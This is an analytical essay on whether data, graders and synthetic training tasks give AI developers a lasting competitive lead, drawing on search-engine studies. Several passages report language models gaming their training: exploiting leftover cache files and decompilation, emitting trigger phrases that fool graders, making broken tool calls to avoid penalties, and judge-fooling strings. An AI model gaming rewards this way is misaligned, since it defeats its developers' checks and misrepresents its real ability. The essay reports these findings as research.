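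But data collected for one purpose don't always help with another. Hagiu and Wright discuss x.ai, a start-up unrelated to Elon Musk's company, which built an AI agent that arranged meetings by email. Google had far more email and calendar data, but x.ai's founder said none of it was useful for building such an agent, because it contained no examples of people replying to one. Records of office work are similarly limited for reinforcement learning, because they don't show what would have happened if a model had acted differently from the worker.

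### A claimed threshold for AI

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, January 2026) applies the flywheel idea to companies that build large language models. In its model, each developer's capability depends on computing power and data. More capable models attract more use, which produces new data, while existing data gradually go out of date. Zhang and Zhang conclude that market structure depends on a ratio: how fast developers extract data from use, divided by how fast data decay. The market remains a stable oligopoly if this ratio is below a critical value, but a small lead grows into a monopoly if it is above. Their simulation puts the critical value at about 1.5, and they set the industry's current value at 1.2.

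If that were right, regulators would have a number to watch. The derivation doesn't support it, however. In words, the condition for monopoly is:

(data gained ÷ data lost) × (response of use to capability) × (response of capability to data) > restoring force

The first term is supposed to reflect extraction and decay, but it equals 1 whatever the two rates are, because Zhang and Zhang evaluate the condition at a steady state. Each developer's stock of data is constant in that state, so the data it gains equal the data it loses. A developer that extracts twice as much from each user ends up with twice the stock and loses twice as much data each year. If the stock grows steadily instead, the term is somewhat above 1, but the extraction rate still cancels out.

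The numbers don't match either. With four developers and the paper's baseline values, the response of use to capability is 2.5 × (1 − 1/4), or 1.875, and the response of capability to data is 1.3 × 0.65, or 0.845. Their product is about 1.58, against a restoring force of 0.6. The baseline market is therefore unstable under the printed condition, although Zhang and Zhang describe it as stable. Perhaps they meant the first term to be the extraction rate divided by the decay rate. The critical value would then be 0.6 ÷ 1.58, or 0.38, which is far below both 1.5 and the baseline of 1.2.

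The restoring force is also a problem. Zhang and Zhang use the speed at which a lagging developer's model loses value, but elsewhere in the paper the same penalty drives what they call a "Death Spiral", in which a developer that falls behind loses revenue, invests less and falls further behind. This penalty should push developers apart, so it appears to be on the wrong side of the condition. The simulated threshold of 1.5 may come from another feature of the simulation, but the algebra doesn't explain it, and it would be a mistake to base policy on that threshold.

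Whether a lead grows depends on how strongly each step of the loop responds to the one before. Suppose a model that is 1% better than its rival attracts 2% more use and so gains 2% more data. The lead grows if that extra data improves the next model by more than 1%, and shrinks if the improvement is smaller. Nobody can tell from theory alone which case applies to AI, and the answer may differ between coding and law.

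Hagiu and Wright argue that a leader can't gain a lasting advantage from data that lose their relevance quickly. That's true of stored data, but a firm with more users also replaces its data faster, and decay doesn't remove that advantage. If a developer's tasks go out of date as its models improve, its ability to keep producing good new ones should matter more than the size of its archive.

Turning use into data may be the weakest part of the loop for AI. Hagiu considers naturally strong loops rare. Search engines have one because a click shows what the user wanted, and the learning is fully automated. Chatbots have to ask people to rate answers or choose between them, and most other products need paid staff somewhere in the process. Leading AI developers spend large sums on commissioned tasks, which suggests that they don't get everything they need from their users. More users still bring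 in more revenue to spend on tasks, but a rival with enough money can match that spending.

### What a lasting lead would require

Hagiu and Wright conclude that customer data create a strong position only when the value they add is high, lasting and proprietary, rivals have few substitutes, and the resulting improvements are hard to copy. Adapting these conditions to grading pipelines and adding what the formal models contribute gives seven conditions. Failing any one of the first five would seriously weaken the case for a lasting lead in capability. The last two depend more on the market.

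- Better graders and tasks have to make a large difference to the finished model, compared with more chips or a better training method.
- The gains have to continue as the collection grows. If the first few thousand tasks in a subject provide most of the benefit, followers can get it cheaply.
- The leader has to replace outdated tasks faster than its rivals can.
- Rivals must be unable to get close substitutes from public code, vendors or their own task generators.
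- Rivals must also be unable to copy the results, for example by training on the leader's outputs.
- What the leader learns has to help it win new customers. If it helps only existing ones, the leader has loyal customers but not necessarily a better model.
- Catching up has to cost more, or take longer, than a rival's investors will accept.

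## What happened when data advantages were measured?

The best measurements of the value of extra data come from web search. Microsoft, which owns Bing, has told the European Commission that the amount of data needed is a significant barrier to entry. Google says the returns to more data diminish quickly. The evidence mostly supports Google's claim when a rival is already large, and Microsoft's when it is small.

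### Diminishing returns

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied sales forecasts at Amazon. Statistical theory suggests that forecast errors shrink in line with:

1/√N + 1/√T

Here N is the number of products in the data and T is the number of periods each has been on sale. Halving either term takes four times as much data. Going from 25 periods of sales history to 100 cuts the second term from 0.20 to 0.10, but cutting it to 0.05 takes 400 periods. In practice, longer histories did improve Amazon's forecasts, while adding more products made almost no difference, apparently because data on other products doesn't help much in predicting the sales of a particular one.

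Returns also diminish in search. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's internal logs to follow 43,991 search terms that nobody had entered on Bing in the previous year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. This rate tends to drift down over a query's life for reasons unrelated to quality. People who look up a news event late, for example, may only want to check its date. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only the changes that came from Bing putting a different page at the top. The result is close to a logarithm:

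gain in click-through rate ≈ 0.0056 × ln(new amount of data ÷ old amount)

Ten times the data raises a query's click-through rate by about 1.3 percentage points, whether the query goes from 10 searches to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000, so the same gain takes 90 more searches for a rare query and 9,000 more for a common one. Allcott and colleagues estimate that having Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, which is 13 more clicks on the top result per thousand searches.

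The full estimate by Allcott and colleagues, which flattens slightly less than a logarithm, implies a gain of 1.5 points for a query that goes from 300 searches to 1,900. An earlier paper, *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017), found a similar gain of about 2 points using logs from two large search engines. The paper noted that data might matter only "in a range that any viable entrant could easily achieve".

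### Rare queries

An entrant may struggle to reach that range if most searches are for things people seldom look up. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, tested this in April 2020 with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. Cliqz kept its algorithm and web page index unchanged and produced results for 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to all of it. Two research assistants and 563 paid online workers then rated the results for 493 of the queries from 1 to 7. They also rated results from Google and Bing, without knowing which search engine had produced which.

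The changes in rating below are relative to using all of Cliqz's data and come from a regression in the online appendix to *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*

| Share of Cliqz's data used | Most popular queries (11% of searches) | Rare queries (18%) | Rarest queries (56%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 20% | 0.00 | −0.35 | −0.52 |
| 10% | +0.05 | −0.73 | −0.93 |
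| 1% | −0.61 | −2.78 | −2.79 |

For the most popular queries, a tenth of the data was enough. For the two rare groups, which together make up 74% of searches, results were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Cliqz also trailed larger search engines by more on rare queries than on popular ones. On the most popular queries, it scored 6.13, close to Google's 6.32 and Bing's 6.40. On the rarest, it scored 4.70, against 5.70 for Google and 5.46 for Bing.

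The experiment may exaggerate the value of the last part of the data. Cliqz simulated smaller datasets by scaling down each page's click count and rounding down, so a page with one recorded click dropped out at every level below 100%. Deleting half the clicks at random would have kept about half of those pages. On the other hand, Klein and colleagues point out that Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets, and retraining would probably have made the results worse.

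### How both studies can be right

Allcott and colleagues find that more data would help Bing only a little, while Klein and colleagues find it would help Cliqz noticeably. The main difference is the search engines' size. Bing has about 11% of the US desktop market that Allcott and colleagues studied, so Google sees roughly eight times as many searches there. Google's lead over Cliqz was far larger. If click-through rate rises with the logarithm of data over such a wide range, a thousandfold increase in data adds 3.9 points, three times as much as a tenfold increase.

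Whether a query is rare also depends on whose data is used. Klein and colleagues sorted queries by how often Cliqz's sample of users entered them in one week, and the typical query they classed as rare appeared once. Google might receive the same query thousands of times a year. In Bing's logs, only 38.7% of searches were for queries that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year. Bing therefore has useful data on many searches for which Cliqz had almost none.

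The ratings fit this explanation, since Bing was only 0.24 points behind Google on the rarest queries while Cliqz was 1.00 behind. Bing also had far more money than Cliqz to spend on its algorithm and index, so data may not account for the whole difference.

The policy conclusions are harder to reconcile. Klein and colleagues call data sharing "a necessary condition" for competition in search, though not a sufficient one. "Necessary" seems too strong, since Bing came close to matching Google without Google's data. Their experiment shows that more data would improve a small search engine, but they leave open whether Cliqz could ever have matched Google. Two days after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

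### Better results and more customers

Better results attract customers only if people notice them and are willing to switch. Allcott and colleagues tested this in spring 2024 with 2,354 American desktop users who installed a browser extension. Their analysis covered the 1,461 who stayed to the end. When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, only 1.2% chose Bing. They offered other Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% switched. A third of those who switched kept using Bing after the payments ended, often because it was better than they had expected. Many of them had apparently avoided Bing because they had little experience with it.

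For some of the paid users, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. These users rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall isn't statistically significant, although the data are consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

When Allcott and colleagues simulated giving Bing all of Google's search and click data, Google's market share stayed at 88.9%. By contrast, removing switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%.

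The researchers call their data-sharing result speculative because it depends on strong assumptions. They assume that more searches affect clicks only through which results Bing shows and in what order, and they extrapolate from new queries to established ones. Their estimate of how users respond to quality is also imprecise. When they repeated the simulation with the strongest response their data allowed, sharing had a larger effect, but it was still minor compared with the effect of removing the other obstacles.

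The same simulation gives a rough measure of the data flywheel's strength. When quality could change with market share, the effects of other policies were only about 1% larger. Each gain in users led to a further gain only about a hundredth as large, so at Google's and Bing's current sizes the flywheel seems far too weak to explain Google's dominance. It may have been stronger when both companies were small.

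Microsoft invested heavily in Bing's technology, building ChatGPT into it in February 2023, but Klein and colleagues report that global market shares had barely moved by September 2024.

### Combining data and borrowing them

Estimates of the value of more searches can miss the value of knowing more about each user. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) studied this using Yahoo logs of about 80 million searches by 29 million users for 67,000 keywords, covering 32 days in July and August 2010. They counted a result as good if the user's last click was on the top link. Results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it, and they improved faster when Yahoo had more data on those people. A click is more informative when the search engine can match it to other users with similar tastes.

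Within-user data can therefore speed up across-user learning, so the two are less separate than in the economic models. Schäfer and Sapi warn that economists who ignore this could underestimate the advantages of scale. But their data are observational, so users with long histories may also differ from others in ways that affect the results.

A smaller firm can sometimes pay to use what a leader has learned. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment with a Chinese technology company that bought autocomplete suggestions from the country's leading search engine. For 108 days in 2021, the company withheld the search engine's suggestions from about half of 2.3 million users and showed them only its own. Those users' clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6% on average. The drop was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks but about 4% in the last few.

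Lei and colleagues think the company's own suggestions improved as it gathered more data, although they call their evidence suggestive. If they are right, the company rebuilt about half of the leader's contribution in under four months, and buying suggestions had been slowing its own progress.

### What carries over to AI training

The diminishing returns found in search data probably apply to training tasks in some form. If tasks in one subject behave like searches for one query, each tenfold increase in tasks brings the same improvement. At $200 to $2,000 per task, going from 10,000 tasks to 100,000 would cost $18 million to $180 million. Going from 100,000 to a million would cost ten times as much, so a developer with fewer tasks would pay less than the leader for the same improvement.

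A leader's extra data should help most with rare cases. For AI developers these might be faults in obscure software or unusual tax problems, and a developer with more users will come across more of them. Judging by search, that would be a large advantage over a start-up and a modest one over a rival with a tenth as many users. However, a model may learn something from common tax problems that helps with unusual ones, whereas Amazon's forecasts hardly benefited from data on other products. The more skills transfer in this way, the less a follower needs its own examples of every rare case.

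The weak link between quality and customers in search may not carry over so well to AI. Search engines are free, and people seldom compare them. A business choosing a coding agent can test several on its own work, so it may respond much more to quality. That would make the flywheel stronger in AI than in search. Ordinary chatbot users may behave more like search users, in which case a popular developer could keep its customers without having the best model.

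The biggest difference between search and AI is that AI developers can buy or make tasks. A search engine can't commission a record of what millions of people wanted when they typed a query. Cliqz collected anonymised searches, including Google searches, from people who had its browser or Firefox extension, but it still had too few. An AI developer that lacks unusual tax problems can hire accountants to write some, or try to generate them with another model. If these substitutes are good enough, a lead in users should protect an AI developer less than it protects a search engine.

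The search studies also provide little evidence about the quality of graders. They measure the value of having more clicks, and a few misleading clicks matter little among thousands of good ones. But a faulty grader can reward the same mistake every time a model makes it, and adding more tasks with the same fault wouldn't help. If the leading developers' advantage comes from better graders rather than more tasks, it could be much larger than the returns to data in search suggest.

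## Do graders and verifier corpora give a lasting lead?

If private pipelines give a lasting lead, knowing how to build graders probably contributes more to it than owning many tasks. A rival can buy tasks, but it can't see the loopholes a leader found and closed to get its own graders working. Patel and AJ say engineers often notice a bug in an environment only after a model has exploited it. Anthropic greatly reduced reward hacking in its Claude 4 models through better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring during training. Patel and AJ say this took "immense amounts of expertise and know-how".

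*Introducing Composer 2.5*, published by the coding-tool maker Cursor, describes two shortcuts that a model found during training. (SpaceX now owns the tool and calls it Grok Build, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.) In this kind of training task, an AI agent deletes a feature from working software and the model has to rebuild it. The model recovered the details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and it reconstructed an outside programming interface by decompiling Java code. Cursor caught both shortcuts with monitoring tools. Competitors can now guard against these two, but not against the ones that developers have kept private.

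Better graders also let developers get more out of computing power, which costs them far more than tasks do. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared graders that score only the final result with graders that also score at least three intermediate steps. The more detailed scoring improved results as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts at each task, so a developer could get the same result with 29% to 52% fewer attempts.

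### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of graders' errors. They concluded that a grader's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors.

Random errors mostly slow training down. The strength of the remaining signal is:

J = 1 − (share of wrong attempts accepted) − (share of correct attempts rejected)

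A grader that accepts 10% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of correct ones has a J of 0.7 (1 − 0.1 − 0.2). When J is zero, the model learns nothing, and when J is negative, the model gets worse. For *Rate or Fate?* (2026), researchers trained a small model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the test results. With accurate grading, the trained model solved 20.8% of problems. With J at 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most grading errors were rejections of correct attempts and 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones.

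Some models tolerate a lot of this noise. When other researchers reversed the scores on 40% of math questions, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, against 75.9% with correct scores. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Grader errors that a model can trigger at will are far more damaging. In one controlled experiment, a grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. In another case, a language model acting as judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

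Improving a grader's general accuracy helps much less. One math checker was far more accurate than the standard one, but using it in training added only 0.8 points. A follower therefore needs graders without loopholes that its own model can find, but they don't have to match the leader's graders case by case. Gupta and Joshi note that a weak model can't exploit a trigger it never produces. The leader meets each new kind of hack first, and a follower may have months to prepare for it.

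This evidence comes mostly from small models and math. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and few used models above 32 billion parameters. None of the studies trained agents on long tasks while measuring the graders' errors, although developers increasingly want such tasks.

### Exact checkers

Programs that compare math answers with a reference answer rarely accept a wrong one, but they reject many correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers recognise 86% to 93% of correct math answers but only 35% to 58% of correct answers in general science. Much of the problem comes from how the checkers are configured. Four configurations of widely used math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the reference. Any competent team can find and fix such faults in public software.

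Tests for code have the opposite weakness. For 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests even though it was known to be wrong. But repairs can be cheap. In the same study, an automated process fixed 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60. Other researchers strengthened the graders for a set of agent tasks and cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of real successes.

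Eleven tasks is a tiny sample, and the process repaired loopholes that an attacker had already found. Exact checkers still seem unlikely to give a lasting lead, because a follower can run the same attacks and repairs on its own tasks. A leader's remaining advantage is probably in the environment around the tests, where a forgotten cache file can reveal the answer even if the tests are sound.

### Rubric judges

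Judging with a language model is less reliable than using a rule-based checker. On one math test, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, was 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the model.

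A rubric can also contain the wrong criteria. In a medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge became less reliable as training went on. The share of newly credited criteria that the model hadn't actually met rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend, but when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Any company can rent a stronger judge, but that won't fix a rubric that omits important criteria.

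Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, makes a similar argument in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Someone writing a rubric for a slide deck has to anticipate perhaps ten good approaches and dozens of mistakes. He says a model can't reliably write such a rubric for its own work because it might get half the criteria wrong. Mercor has the model attempt each task ten times, then uses software and human reviewers to check whether the scores make sense. Foody sells this service and has an interest in presenting it as difficult, but the medical experiment also suggests that it is difficult.

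There is also some direct evidence that one round of fixes isn't enough. Researchers searched for short strings that fooled judges and then trained the judges to reject them. This cut the average number of wrong acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. When they searched again, they found new strings that the improved judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

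Rubric judges in specialised fields seem the most likely kind of grader to support a lead, because their faults are hard to see, take experts to correct, and can reappear as the model improves. However, vendors hold much of the know-how and can use it for other customers, even if they keep some project teams exclusive to one customer. A developer's own staff can also take what they know to a rival.

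### Rewards from live use

Products with many users generate feedback that vendors can't easily supply. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues for a data flywheel in which "the broader the deployment, the richer the signal". Cursor has published figures for two attempts to train on this signal.

Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Tab should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

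0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each update and collect the data for the next one. In September 2025 it reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the training mostly taught the model when not to make a suggestion.

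By March 2026, Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, its coding agent, and could release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report the results of a comparison on live users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

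The first two gains are small and would matter most if they accumulated over many versions. Comparisons between versions are also hard to interpret. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users change their prompts in response to a model's earlier answers, so two versions can receive different requests.

Live feedback is also open to reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make hacks easier to catch, because a model that games its reward soon annoys them.

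That works only if the company measures the right reactions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, its coding assistant Copilot originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub later also counted how much of the suggested code users kept. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes two general problems with learning from users' behaviour. There are no clear negative examples, since a user who ignores an answer may not have disliked it, and the answers that get a reaction aren't a representative sample. For another Copilot feature, GitHub built a separate grader so it could train on code that had no user reactions.

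Reward models trained on preferences also go out of date, because the model they grade keeps changing. Old preference data can't correct for behaviors the model has developed since the data was collected. Cursor tries to train each version of its model only on reactions to that version. Gupta and Joshi leave most research on preference models out of their review, but they describe related failures in reward models that score reasoning steps. In one study, 43% of the reward a model gained in training disappeared when its answers were reworded, so the reward model had partly been scoring style.

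A continuing flow of users is therefore worth more than an archive of past preferences. Rivals can't buy that flow, and it lasts as long as the product stays popular. But published gains are mainly in how pleasant and efficient the product is, and there is little public evidence that live feedback makes a model much more capable.

User data may help more in choosing which tasks to build. Realistic tasks can look very different from those in public benchmarks. Cursor made a benchmark from its engineers' real coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and the typical request is 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055. But any software company could collect such tasks from its own staff, even without customers.

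Many companies with users also can't train freely on those users' data. Kourabi and Patel think Google could learn a great deal from how people use Docs and Sheets, but that internal politics is a bigger obstacle than technology. Customer confidentiality is another obstacle. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a potential problem that engineers discovered while SpaceX was buying Cursor.

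The benefits also reach smaller developers. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and trained it for coding. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the resulting model, Composer 2.5, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

### How stored tasks lose value

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. Cursor's Composer came to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones during the training run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

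The rate at which tasks expire determines how much a head start is worth. Suppose a leader and a newcomer add the same number of tasks each quarter, and a fixed share, d, of each firm's stock expires. The leader's stock has stopped growing because it loses as many tasks as it adds. After n quarters, the newcomer has this fraction of the leader's stock:

1 − (1 − d)^n

Foody says some frontier laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, or 150,000 a quarter. At that rate:

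| Tasks expiring each quarter | Leader's stock | Newcomer's stock after a year | Newcomer's share | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,000,000 | 556,000 | 19% | 11 years |
| 15% | 1,000,000 | 478,000 | 48% | 3.5 years |
| 25% | 600,000 | 410,000 | 68% | 2 years |

A newcomer that adds tasks twice as fast as the leader has more tasks than the leader by the third quarter if 25% of tasks expire each quarter, but needs more than three years to get there if 5% do.

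Nobody publishes the rate at which tasks expire, but the pass-rate limits allow a rough guess. As a model's pass rate rises from 2% to 70%, its odds of success go from 1:49 to 7:3, a little under seven doublings. If the odds double every quarter and tasks are spread evenly over that range, about 15% of them expire each quarter. If progress is twice as fast, about 29% do. Rapid progress therefore reduces the advantage a leader gets from its archive, as long as the newcomer can keep buying suitable tasks.

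The calculation is unfair to newcomers in one way, since tasks that the leader has retired may still suit a weaker model. But it also omits two of the leader's advantages. The leader's model keeps the skills it learned from retired tasks, while a newcomer has to teach them from scratch unless it starts from an open-weight model that already has them. The leader may also have tasks that are still too hard for its model. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended including some tasks with a 0% pass rate, since they become learnable later in training.

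A newcomer can also buy ready-made tasks. Foody says Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on datasets that it sells to several customers, mostly younger AI companies. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge has sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments did much to improve their Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6 models. But they also say that most environment start-ups work under exclusive contracts, so a newcomer can buy only part of what the leaders have.

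Most of these tasks don't depend on user data. For one legal dataset, Mercor had lawyers from large firms write scenarios based on projects they had worked on. Training an open-weight GLM model on 1,800 tasks, with about $500,000 of computing, raised its corporate law score from 4.7% to 26.6%. The test was Mercor's own and closely resembled the training tasks, so the gain in ordinary legal work may be smaller.

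### More tasks or more varied ones

The disadvantage of having a smaller stock of tasks depends on how much additional tasks improve a model. A study by He and colleagues measured this for agents by training models with up to 14 billion parameters on different amounts of data. It defined a model's shortfall as the negative logarithm of its success rate. The part of the shortfall that more data could remove was proportional to D^−α, where D is the amount of data and a higher α means this part shrinks faster as data increases.

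| What increases tenfold | α | Cut in the removable shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Separate codebases, apps or websites | 0.44 | 64% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 45% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 22% |

Returns to tasks diminish, since each further 45% cut in the removable shortfall takes ten times as many tasks. This makes the newcomer's position look better in the catch-up calculation. With 68% of the leader's tasks, its removable shortfall is about 10% larger than the leader's, and with 19%, about 55% larger. He and colleagues are confident in the ranking of the three exponents but not in their exact values, which may well differ for frontier models.

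Variety mattered more than volume. When a model trained in only a few environments, adding tasks barely improved its performance. In a coding experiment by He and colleagues, drawing the same number of environments, 64, from eight codebases instead of one raised the success rate on unfamiliar codebases from 18.0% to 26.1%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *DIVE* when they taught a small model to use software tools. Expanding the tools from one field to four, while keeping the number of examples at 12,000, improved results on unfamiliar tests more than increasing web research examples from 12,000 to 48,000. In this comparison, the model learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions. Reinforcement learning then added 5.6 points with four fields and 4.6 with one, so variety seems to help there too.

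Other results are less clear. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns from adding environments, based on a larger gain from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the gain per environment may not have fallen. *CUA-Gym* (2026) found only a modest benefit from spreading 3,000 examples over 80 environments instead of 10, and treats variety and volume as complements.

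A developer may not use most of a large archive. One training run in *AgentMercury* (2026) used only 3,200 of 43,300 available tasks (7.4%), but these covered 53.5% of the environments. A frontier developer has the computing power to use many more tasks, but a random sample can preserve much of an archive's variety.

The codebases, applications and company records that the tasks are built on may therefore be the most durable part of a corpus, because their owner can write new tasks in them when the old ones expire. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just to get another private codebase for training. But a newcomer doesn't need the leader's codebases. The models in these experiments benefited from variety, which a different set of private codebases could provide just as well.

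## Do synthetic task generators favour the leader or its rivals?

Synthetic task generators could do much of the work that developers now pay people to do. Followers can fill much of their pipelines cheaply if an ordinary model can run a good generator, but the leaders' advantage could reinforce itself if a good generator needs the best model available. Systems published in 2026 provide partial evidence about which model a good generator needs.

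### How a generator works

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator for tasks in a terminal, where users control a computer by typing commands. The program picks a subject, some skills, a difficulty level and an imagined user, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro turns the combination into instructions. The same model then writes the environment, including the software to install and the files to work on, followed by the tests used for grading.

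Generators then check their tasks. *CLI-Universe* (2026) keeps a task only if its tests fail before a reference solution runs and pass afterwards. But a reference solution follows only one route and may miss problems that a model meets on another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore used agents to attempt the tasks and a language model to inspect successful attempts for reward hacking. A task that every attempt fails may be either hard or broken, so *SETA* (2026) uses a judge model to classify such tasks from the tests and the logs of the attempts. The last step is to keep tasks with a useful pass rate.

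Synthetic task generators often produce faulty tasks. According to *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), models could complete only 48.6% of one set of generated web tasks at first, but 90.7% after three rounds of automated repair. Ivison and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to audit their terminal tasks. The audit flagged 76.4% of the graders as too weak to enforce a correct solution and found that 10.9% of the tasks gave away the answer in the starting files. The same model then rewrote the faulty tasks.

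### Planting bugs in working code

*SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, to introduce realistic bugs into working code. The training used a single graphics card and 13,407 real bug fixes, reversed so that each turns working code into faulty code. The trained model reads a working file and proposes a change meant to introduce a bug. If the change makes at least one previously passing test fail, another model writes a bug report to complete the task. The project's existing tests serve as the grader, and the original code proves that a solution exists.

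With up to five tries each, this generator produced a usable task for 72.6% of the code snapshots. A version that first describes the bug in words, then has a second model make the edit, succeeded for 94.0%. The simpler version used about 17,450 tokens per task. At $15 per million tokens, the price used earlier to estimate training costs, each task costs about 26 cents, compared with $200 to $2,000 for a commissioned task. The simpler version can also reuse the same code, producing 4,192 distinct usable bugs from 200 tries on each of 50 files, or about 84 per file.

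Those figures leave out the work of finding suitable code. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) screened more than 1,000 repositories and kept 77, because the rest couldn't be installed automatically or had no working tests.

The bugs were hard to fix. Four coding models solved an average of 42% of the simpler version's tasks and 31% of the other's, compared with 88% of SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues also tried prompting general models to rewrite parts of the code. The four coding models solved 58% of the tasks that an untrained Qwen3.5-9B made this way and 49% of those from DeepSeek's larger V4 Flash. With a second prompting method, they solved 59% of the tasks from each. Training the small model on real fixes increased difficulty more than using a bigger model did. But the study didn't measure how much models improve when trained on these tasks, and a task can be hard simply because its bug report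 is unclear.

### Building tasks in desktop software

A desktop application doesn't come with tests, so the generator has to write a grader from scratch. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a project by Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Z.ai, divided the work among three agents. One proposes a task and writes code that inspects the final state of the computer. The second reviews the instructions and the grader's logic. The third acts on a simulated computer to check whether the goal is reachable and the grader responds correctly. Without the reviewing agent, the share of graders that ran at all fell from 94.5% to 62.3%.

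The generator also adjusts its tasks to the performance of the model in training. When the model fails a task, the generator finds the first wrong step and splits the task into easier ones. It chains similar tasks into a harder one when the model succeeds. The generator produced more than 24,000 candidates, of which nearly 3,000 passed every filter. Lv and colleagues put the cost at about $1 per accepted task. Even if that means $1 per candidate, each task that passed every filter cost only about $8.

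Training on these tasks, along with a more efficient training method, raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model from 41.8% to 68.7% on OSWorld, a test of computer use. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 72.7%. The comparison favours the small model, because its training tasks covered the same applications as the test. Its graders agreed with human experts on only 82.5% of a sample of attempts.

### Models that set their own problems

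In self-play, one model proposes problems and another, sometimes a copy of the first, tries to solve them. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses problems in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check every answer. A common reward for the proposer is 1 minus the solver's pass rate, given only when some attempts succeed and some fail. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The proposer also has to attempt its own task, and the states it reaches along the way become the grader's checklist.

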